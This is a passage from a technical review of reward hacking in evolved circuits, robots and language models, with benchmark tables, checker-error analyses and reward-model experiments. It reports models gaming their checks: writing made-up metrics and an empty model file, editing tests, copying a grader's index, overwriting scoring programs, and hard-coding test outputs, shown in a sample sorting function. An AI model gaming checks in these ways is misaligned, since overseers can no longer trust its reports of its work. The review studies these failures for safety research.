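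In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope used to check them was plugged in, because current was leaking to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite heavy filtering of the power supply. They worked again after the computer reset the switches in the original order, whether the iron was on or off, but not if it used a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuits depended on electric charge left behind by setting the switches in the original order.

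Even the successful oscillators relied on details nobody had chosen. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30%, and simulated copies of the circuits did not oscillate.

Adrian Thompson obtained a similar result in the 1990s with a chip that distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Bird and Layzell explain that the chip had none of the usual timing components and depended on a subtle analog property, possibly stray capacitance. But it did perform its intended task, so it is a much weaker example of reward hacking than the radio.

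The radio was useless as an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, and they present it as only the second device known to have built its own novel sensor. They argue that a simulation could not have produced it in practice, because programmers would have had to decide in advance which outside signals could affect the circuit. Dharna and colleagues apply the same lesson to safety and conclude that in the real world, training may exploit anything that can influence the score.

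### Robots and their sensors

Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples includes an exploit by a Lego Mindstorms robot. Vamplew (2004) gave the robot three actions (forward, turn left and turn right) and rewarded it for staying on a path. According to *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a copy of the list, the robot learned to move backward along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, so it never had to follow the path around a curve. Anyone watching could see this exploit, unlike the radio, which took an oscilloscope to find.

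Custard Smingleigh described a similar result on Twitter after connecting a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The reward encouraged speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backward because it has no bumpers on the back. This is one person's short account, without data, but the mechanism is plausible. The designer wanted the robot to avoid all collisions but could penalize only those the sensors detected.

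Neither robot's exploit depended on an error in the physics, and an accurate simulator would reproduce both. The same is true of the arm that Luo and colleagues trained on a learned reward model. The arm opened the wrong drawer both in simulation and on real hardware.

Sensors can also malfunction in ways that raise the reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built two such malfunctions into the MuJoCo simulator. One gave a four-legged robot a bonus when it moved fast and hit the ground hard. This imitates saturation in an inertial measurement unit, which tracks the robot's own motion, when the true value exceeds the sensor's range. The other gave a running robot a bonus when it moved fast with its front end low, imitating the failure of a sensor that estimates speed from images.

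A standard learning algorithm found and exploited both bonuses, although random movement was unlikely to trigger either. The experiment shows that training can find a malfunction that increases reward, but not how often real sensors have one, because Opryshko and colleagues planted the flaws themselves.

### What the public list can show

In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in the list, gathered from older lists and other researchers' contributions. The copy has 69 entries, the newest from 2023. Most are cases of specification gaming, which is usually distinguished from goal misgeneralization. The entries divide roughly as follows.

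| Setting | Entries |
|---|---|
| Physical robots | 1 |
| Physical circuits | 2 |
| Simulated robots | about 10 |
| Language models | 7 |
| Everything else, mostly video games, simulated creatures and other software | about 49 |

The number of simulated robots is approximate because some entries could count as either robots or animated creatures. The only physical robot is Vamplew's, and the circuits are the evolved radio and Thompson's chip.

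The list counts exploits, not training projects, and most evolutionary robotics research takes place in simulation, so the list doesn't show that physical robots rarely exploit their rewards. If researchers had run 50 projects in simulation for every one on hardware, one physical case against ten simulated ones would mean that exploits were five times as common per project on hardware. Nobody has counted the projects, so exploits could be either more or less common on hardware than in simulation.

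An exploit also gets on the list only if someone recognizes it and submits it. A simulated creature that flies off the screen makes a funny video, but a physical robot that does something odd may just look broken. This copy of the list has only one physical robot, so restoring the Roomba, which was in an earlier version, would double the count.

Two of the language model entries are conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted on the wrong date and threatened a user. The list gives the flawed goal in both cases as predicting the next word, so neither clearly involves a reward from post-training. This copy of the list also predates most reinforcement learning on unit tests, the source of many later exploits.

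The list shows that exploits occur in all of these settings, including on real hardware. It also helps answer the narrower question of how many of the simulated exploits depended on impossible physics.

### Whether physical constraints help

Some exploits clearly depended on simulator errors and would earn no reward on physical hardware. One simulated robot slid along the ground instead of walking by pushing one leg into the other, which produced forces that don't exist in reality. Another reached high speeds by spinning until a number in the simulator overflowed. Several simulated creatures gained extra energy by clapping body parts together or sinking slightly into the floor.

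Most of the simulated robots on the list, however, did things that a real robot could also do:

- An arm that was supposed to push a block to a target on a table moved the table.
- An arm that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another flipped the block over, because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face.
- A four-legged robot that was supposed to balance a ball on its back dropped the ball into a hole in its leg joint and walked on.

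The simulated claw that fooled human raters by hovering between the object and the camera is another example. In all of these cases, the flaw was in the reward or the check, so it would remain under real physics.

Another argument for physical constraints is that they slow the search for exploits, because training finds exploits by trying variations and a physical robot can't try many. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, evolved gaits and leg lengths directly on a four-legged robot. Each experiment had 192 trials of up to about a minute. Someone had to step in every one to five minutes because the robot had fallen or was too close to the edge of the test area.

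Nygaard and colleagues report no exploits, but that is weak evidence that real physics prevents them. Only ten numbers described each candidate, and a built-in controller turned eight of them into a regular crawl, so few strange behaviors were possible. The search also had only 192 trials in which to find one.

Trials on physical hardware can be fast. Each trial of the evolved radio took less than 8 milliseconds, with less than 1 to set the switches, 5 for the equipment to settle and 2 for the measurement. 192 such trials take about a second and a half, plus the computer's time between them, while the quadruped's 192 trials could take more than three hours. The protection therefore comes from slow trials, not from physical hardware alone.

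The protection that slow trials give against exploits could also weaken as trials become faster and less expensive. Nygaard and colleagues expect faster evaluation and cheaper robots running in parallel to close much of the speed gap with simulation. Better algorithms would have a similar effect because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a strong learner can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Slow trials also make it just as hard to find a good gait as to find an exploit.

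Language model training has little of this protection. A model can write many answers in the time a robot needs for one attempt, no one has to reset it by hand between answers, and bad answers don't wear out equipment.

Motors and power supplies limit a robot's behavior as well as its number of trials. A weak motor rules out violent movements even if they would earn a high reward. But these limits change over time, and a policy can come to depend on the ones it trained with. Nygaard's team took gaits that had evolved at 14.8 volts and tested them again at 12 volts, which cut the motors' speed and torque by about 20%. The fastest gait slowed from 8.96 to 5.59 m per minute, a loss of 38%, while the slowest lost only 2%. The team notes that a draining battery or worn gears could have a similar effect. Even training on hardware can therefore leave a performance gap between training and later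 use, though this isn't reward hacking, because the fast gaits were fast at the original voltage.

Despite these partial protections, a policy acting in the real world may find things to exploit that its designers never considered. Krakovna and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a traffic management system whose designers might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security flaws. A capable enough system could learn to use one. They also point out that any reward has a physical form, such as a number on a computer or a preference in someone's head. A policy acting in the world might be able to change that physical form, which a policy confined to a sandboxed simulation can't do.

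Searching is also riskier on hardware. In simulation, a fall ends the rollout but damages nothing. Nygaard's team capped the commanded speed at 10 m per minute because a robot attempting long steps at a high rate could damage itself. Such limits also help mitigate reward hacking. People may be at risk too. A simulated pancake-flipping robot on Krakovna's list was rewarded for how long the pancake stayed off the ground, so it learned to throw the pancake as high as possible. A strong physical arm trained on the same reward could injure someone nearby, even on attempts that earned little reward.

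Hardware damage does not necessarily discourage the behavior that causes it. If the reward measures only distance traveled, a gait that slowly grinds down a gear earns full reward until the gear fails.

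## Exploits of programmed checks: unit tests, answer checkers and goal conditions

The programs that score language models can be as narrow as a robot's reward for distance. A unit test runs a function on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. An answer checker compares only the final answer with an answer key.

### Training on pass or fail

Training on such checks often uses GRPO, the algorithm that Li and colleagues used for their robot arm. The policy writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one as pass or fail, and training reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average.

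Suppose the problem is to write a function that sorts a list, and the check has three tests. The list [3, 1, 2] must become [1, 2, 3], [9, 4] must become [4, 9], and [5] must stay the same. This function passes all three:

```python
def sort_list(x):
    if x == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if x == [9, 4]:
        return [4, 9]
    return x
```

It returns every other list unchanged, so it fails on any that isn't already sorted. If one of the eight attempts sorts properly, one hard-codes the outputs like this, and six fail, both passing attempts get a weight of +1.73. On a harder problem, where the only passing attempt is hard-coded, that attempt would get +2.65, because the algorithm gives more weight to rare successes. If all eight attempts pass, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

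In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in programmed checks. Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance because the key has 1/2 and the model wrote 0.5. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers mathematically identical to the key. Unit tests more often accept wrong programs, because they cover few inputs. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

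Even formal proof has a version of this problem. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem.

### What the exploits touch

Some exploits, such as hard-coding, change only the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe another in logic puzzles where the model sees labeled examples and has to infer the rule behind them. The checker tests only whether the submission labels the examples correctly. After training on this check, models often listed the examples with their labels instead of stating a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

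In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small classifier in five steps and report the classifier's performance. The agent read the submission checker, which looked for three numbers in a report and for a model file but never loaded the file. It then made up plausible numbers and saved an empty model file.

Some agents change the tests or the program that runs them. One agent in Thaman's benchmark reasoned that adjusting the number of iterations would improve the reported speedup without making the code much faster.

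Gupta and Joshi also report training experiments in which the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. In one set, two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. In another, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up exploiting the scoring program in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

A model can pass a programmed check by copying a stored solution instead of doing the task. Thaman gave OpenAI's o3 a 50 MB service log and asked for the IDs of all entries that met certain conditions. Filtering the log takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the task folder, found an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the IDs in two calls. More tests would expose a hard-coded sorting function but not this exploit, because the copied IDs were correct.

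It is debatable whether copying the index counts as an exploit. The instructions didn't mention the file, but an engineer who found a ready-made index at work would sensibly use it. Thaman counts it as one because the index was not part of the problem as posed. When the file was removed, o3 solved the task properly.

### How often language models use them

Thaman's benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up code and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps, which agents complete separately or in chains of up to seven tasks. The agents have a shell, Python, file access and 15 minutes per task. They are instructed to complete the task, with no mention of cheating or monitoring.

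A grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the correct result on hidden data. The log of commands and file accesses is searched separately for exploits using fixed rules, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and disagreed with the rule-based classification of three, all of which had been flagged as exploits.

Every step also has a hard variant with decoys, tighter limits and two to ten times as much data, but the same available exploits. The table gives Thaman's results for all 13 models.

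| Model | Task success | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
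| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the hard variants more often than the standard tasks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variants and 12 on the standard tasks, so a shortcut saved more work on the hard ones. Exploit rates also rose sharply in chains of five tasks. The fifth step is the first that the grader scores on data the agent can't see, so agents can no longer check their own results.

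The benchmark's best evidence about reinforcement learning comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's exploit rate is 0.6% (95% interval 0.1–2.6%), and R1-Zero's is 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The breakdown by task family is less reliable. V3's four family rates lie between 0.4% and 0.8%, but with the stated sample sizes, a single exploit should change a family's rate by about a percentage point or more.

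DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. R1-Zero's higher exploit rate than V3 could therefore come from the reinforcement learning, from the missing examples, or from both. A low exploit rate is compatible with high performance, since the Claude 4.5 models had low rates and one of them, Opus 4.5, had the highest success rate of all the models.

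Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, made a closer comparison by testing four pairs of models in which developers had trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their tests cover eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In the two programming settings, one unit test has a wrong expected output, so only a program written to return that output can pass every test. In another setting, a file that should contain an article to summarize is empty, and a loose format check accepts an invented summary.

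In all four pairs, the second model exploited its task more often than the first, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it.

Among the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, xAI's Grok 4 exploited tasks at the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so at the lowest. Every model exploited some tasks in most settings.

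Both sets of results describe finished models, not models in training. They measure how readily a model takes shortcuts. This readiness may come from exploits that training rewarded or from a general tendency to search for ways to score well. The newest Claude models in Thaman's table are from the 4.5 generation, and developers have since released several stronger models, whose rates may differ.

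### When training finds the errors

A check can make many errors that training never exploits. Suppose it passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, at random. A correct answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. The difference of 0.6 still favors correct answers, but it is smaller than the difference of 1 that a perfect check would give, so the policy learns more slowly.

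In general the difference is

$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$,

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^{-}$ the share of correct answers that fail. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favors wrong answers.

In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. The formula doesn't guarantee success, though, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

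A policy can learn to cause a checker's systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, but not its random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built both kinds of error into a check for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate check, their two small models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Error built into the check | Effect on training |
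|---|---|
| Random passes or failures | Slower learning, mostly with similar final accuracy |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Fails every answer in English | Slower still, until the models evade the rule |
| Passes answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

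Training can quickly produce ways around a check, as it did with the rule against English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

The two keywords had different effects because the models associated them with different behavior. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and mostly did the arithmetic as before. Soon every answer passed, so the weights went to zero and learning stopped. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. One such output for the sum above was about −33.05, while the correct answer is 79.637. Training reinforced the fake programs, and the models lost their ability to do the sums. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

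Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage:

$C(t) = \dfrac{1}{|S_t|}\displaystyle\sum_{y \in S_t} A^{*}(y)$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger $t$, and $A^{*}(y)$ is the weight a perfect check would give answer $y$. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so a perfect check gives those two +1.73 each and the others −0.58 each. If three answers contain the trigger, $C$ is about 0.96 when two of them are correct and −0.58 when none are.

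Training collapsed when a trigger was common from the start and had a negative $C$. Common triggers with a positive $C$ usually made accuracy level off. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ tended to disappear, because the policy seldom produced them and they didn't come with correct answers.

The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the models end up performing. The team also changed the check that passed answers close to the right one, so that it accepted near misses on only one side. The new check accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided errors teach a model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

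Errors in tests that people actually use can be less harmful than these planted errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 beginner programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used an extended set with about 105 per task.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the false positives were definitely wrong programs. But the two versions scored within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks graded with the extended tests. The share of false positives didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

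One explanation is that each gap in the tests accepts particular wrong programs on a particular task. No single exploit works on all 250 tasks, whereas writing "python" worked on every sum. Zhang repeated the main measurements in two other small models, but a larger model, or one trained for longer, could still learn a more general exploit.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives when accepting wrong answers lets the reward rise while the share of correct answers falls. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of passing answers that are wrong, so correct answers make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. The reward is $p$ alone. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 45% to 42%.

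Their analysis assumes a check that never fails a correct answer, and replaces the noisy steps of real training with a smooth climb toward higher reward. Call the correct answers $G$, the accepted errors $H$ and the rejected answers $N$. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of its log-probability, which gives the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the group's probability fastest. Then $q$ grows exactly when

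$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$.

The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves.

As a simple case of the sorting problem, suppose the policy can give only three answers (the honest function, the hard-coded one and a failing one), and training can adjust the score of each separately. A standard softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so training shifts the policy from honest answers toward hard-coded ones whenever $q$ is above one half. A policy that starts with 10% honest answers and 20% hard-coded ones will increasingly favor hard-coding, even though both earn the same reward. In a real network, different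 answers share parameters, so the first term can favor either honest or hard-coded answers.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the sampled answers, rewards and gradients would be identical if every passing answer were correct. Someone who read the hard-coded function would spot the problem immediately, but they would be using information about correctness that the check did not supply.

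### Goal conditions in robot simulators

The robot version of a unit test is a goal condition, a true-or-false test of the simulator's state. To check whether a bowl is on a plate, a program reads the positions of both objects. Wan and colleagues note that most of the reinforcement learning results in their survey come from LIBERO, where the reward is only whether the goal condition is met. The CALVIN benchmark gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes in order.

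The simulator reports positions exactly, so a goal condition is seldom wrong about what it measures. The risk is that it omits part of the task, as the three sorting tests did. Wan and colleagues say that benchmarks report the success rates of policies much more often than the error rates of their own checks, and that researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of exploit in language models (the logic puzzles) but not in robot policies.

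Older simulated robots did exploit hand-written rewards with similar gaps, as the arm that flipped a Lego block did.

The closest recent candidate is the arm that pushed a can to a pot instead of picking it up. Li and colleagues call this behavior "pushcut". They also found it in a second kind of simulated task, placing one object to the left or right of another, where the robot again learned to push although the demonstrations had shown grasping.

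Li and colleagues present pushing as a valid and more efficient solution, and say the pass-or-fail reward left the policy free to find it. That is reasonable for the task as they defined it, and pushing is an exploit only if the designers also cared how the can got next to the pot. The hard-coded function fails when given a different list, but measuring the can's position again would only confirm that it is in the right place.

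Pushing could also fail outside the simulator, because it depends on sliding contact. Li and colleagues tested their policies on physical arms in four tasks: stacking bowls, placing a cup, picking up a bottle and clicking a bell. They did not use these tasks to test whether the pushing learned in simulation works on a real table.

Checking how a robot reached its goal requires rules about the whole rollout. According to *ManiGuard* (2026), simulated manipulation benchmarks mainly score task success and leave safety implicit. Newer safety tests for LIBERO mostly check one moment at a time, so rules about the order of events are hard to express.

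Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, wrote such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One of them is

$\Box(\text{PlaceInOnset} \rightarrow (\neg\text{Released}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{ObjInside}))$.

Here $\Box$ means "at all times", $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Under this rule, whenever the robot starts to put an object inside something, it must not let go until the object is fully inside. A robot that drops a cup halfway into a cabinet breaks the rule, even if the cup then rolls in and meets the goal condition.

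Huang's team checked seven robot policies against rules of this kind on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. They counted violations per opportunity, so that a policy didn't look safe merely because it did little. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but policies still broke rules in successful rollouts.

The pattern reversed in tasks that involved plating and serving food. Successful rollouts had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with about 0.06 for all rollouts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robots often reached the goal through unsafe contact.

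The experiment tested finished policies, so it doesn't show that training on a goal condition caused the violations. But it suggests that such training might encourage them on the plating tasks, where a reward for success alone would reinforce the rollouts with more violations. The violations resemble a trigger with a positive conditional advantage, which can spread because it accompanies real success.

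On LIBERO, the more successful policies had fewer safety violations per opportunity. On RoboCasa365, a set of more complex kitchen tasks, they had more, but with only five policies this trend could easily be chance.

Huang's safety rules, like goal conditions, rely on the simulator's exact record of objects and contacts. Wan and colleagues report that when roboticists judge success on physical robots, they now usually use pretrained models that interpret images and text.

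## Exploits of learned reward models, for robot video and for text

A learned reward model can score things that a programmed check can't, such as video of a physical robot or the helpfulness of an answer. But its scores depend on what success looked like in its training data, so a policy can earn a high score with behavior that only resembles success.

### From a video or an answer to a score

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes the reward model that Luo's team used for the drawer task. The model builds on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and takes an instruction and eight frames from a video of the robot. After each frame, it estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete.

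The training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For a successful demonstration, the progress targets rise in proportion to elapsed time, so the frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. This doesn't work for failed attempts, where progress can rise and fall. Liang's team therefore also trained the model to compare two videos and predict which one carries out the instruction better. They generated these comparisons automatically by pairing a success with a failure, a normal video with a partly reversed one, or a video of the instructed task with one of another task.

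The comparisons improved the scores. The team measured how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in recordings from unfamiliar scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained only on progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach, using a model that gives each whole video one score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing a successful video with an instruction it doesn't match, or by cutting the video off early.

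A reward model for text gives each finished answer one score and is trained to predict people's choices between pairs of answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this determines only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any predicted choice. Robometer's scores, by contrast, have a fixed scale because its targets run from 0 to 1.

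### The drawer experiment

Liang and colleagues trained a policy on a physical robot arm, starting from a 20% success rate. The policy reached 85% with rewards from Robometer but only 55% with rewards from the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, and training reinforced the mistake.

Luo and colleagues showed that Robometer has the same weakness when an arm has to open the middle drawer and the upper one is already partly open. The arm was controlled by a diffusion policy, which produces motor commands by refining random noise in steps. A rollout counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The simulator measured both distances, so the reward model did not affect these labels.

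Before reinforcement learning, 88 of 512 test rollouts succeeded (17.2%), 72 were wrong-object failures (14.1%) and 352 failed in other ways, mostly by making little progress. Each training run used 5,040 new rollouts. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs for Robometer, five for the simulator's completion measure and three for each of the other rewards.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
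|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The completion measure is the ground-truth control, and the only reward in the table with which the policy learned the task without the exploit. Wrong-object failures increased by at least 9.2 points in each of the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the completion runs.

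The published recipe rewards progress at each step and stops when Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

Even the rise in success under Robometer overstates the improvement. Three more runs per reward brought the total to eight, and the average gain under Robometer was 10.0 points. About half of that gain came from rollouts where the arm opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one further out. With the completion measure, about three quarters of the gain came from rollouts that left the upper drawer alone.

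Luo's team then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm with a cabinet built to the same dimensions as the simulated one. They ran 120 trials each for the starting policy, three of the Robometer runs and three of the completion runs.

| Policy on the physical arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
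| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures has a wide 95% interval, from 4.2 to 25.0, but it was consistent across runs. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of the 40 trials in each Robometer run, and in 3 to 5 of the 40 in each completion run.

### Why Robometer looked accurate

Roboticists would normally check a reward model by testing whether it scores successes above failures. Robometer passes this test, scoring the success higher in 85% of random pairs of one success and one failure from the starting policy. But most of those failures are easy to recognize. Robometer scores the success higher 91% of the time when neither drawer opened far in the failure, but only 54% of the time for wrong-object failures, which is little better than chance. Wrong-object failures make up 17% of all failures, so the overall figure is 0.17 × 54%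 + 0.83 × 91%, or about 85%.

This complicates an encouraging result from Lee and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.83 in simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on recorded rollouts and the success rate of policies trained on it. The two results are compatible, since success rose in Luo's experiment too. Average accuracy may predict how much success improves but not which failures become more common.

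Luo's team also rescored the same videos under different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero, so Robometer responds to the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The score depends on whether a drawer has opened, but depends little on which drawer the instruction names.

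Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. But two tasks drawn from a million recordings usually differ in much more than which drawer is used, so the model could probably learn to tell most pairs apart without learning to distinguish the drawers. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on a different object in the same scene.

Reward models can also make the opposite mistake of reacting to wording that doesn't change the task. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept 2,390 recordings of physical robots fixed and rephrased the instructions, with about nine versions per recording. For example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" became "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". One reward model scored the same video 1 under one of these instructions and 5 under the other.

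The table shows how often a recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different phrasings. The last column covers rewrites that describe the goal instead of the action, or the reverse.

| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Goal or action rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
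| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |

A single contradiction among the nine phrasings counts, so these figures overstate how often any one rewrite changes the verdict. In the last column, individual rewrites reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's original verdict 26% of the time and RoboReward-8B's 4% of the time. The general-purpose models in the table now have successors.

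Jeung's team did not train policies on these scores, but they did use the models to pick the best of several recorded rollouts. Models with fewer contradictions picked rollouts with more real progress, even when the models' average errors were similar. In reinforcement learning, the effect would probably depend on how many phrasings of the instruction the engineers use. With one fixed phrasing, its quirks affect every rollout in the same way, so a policy could learn to exploit them. Varying the phrasing would make the quirks behave more like random noise, which mostly slows learning.

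However, a reward model with stable scores can still miss a change in meaning. RoboReward-8B is among the most consistent models in the table, but in the drawer experiment, when the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to rollouts that had opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that had opened the top one.

### Why the exploit grows

Successes scored slightly higher than wrong-object failures on average (0.64 against 0.61), so it may seem odd that training on Robometer increased both. The explanation comes from the standard objective with a KL penalty. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of rollout $\tau$ under the starting policy, $\pi(\tau)$ its probability under the new policy, and $r(\tau)$ its reward. Training maximizes

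$\displaystyle\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) - \beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(\tau) - \beta\ln(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ must be the same for every rollout. Solving for the new probability gives

$\pi(\tau) = \dfrac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$,

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rollout's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and then all of them are scaled down together. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

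The same applies to a whole class of rollouts, such as all wrong-object failures. Its share is multiplied by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ within the class, divided by the average over all rollouts. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the share is multiplied by approximately

$1 + \dfrac{\bar r_{\text{class}} - \bar r_{\text{all}}}{\beta}$.

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average of the rollouts it competes with, even if successful rollouts score higher.

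In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of rollout, so the relevant average score is the one over all rollouts, 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures both score far above this, and the other failures must average about 0.18 for the overall average to be 0.32. The next table shows the case $1/\beta = 2$, with every rollout given its class's average score.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
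|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

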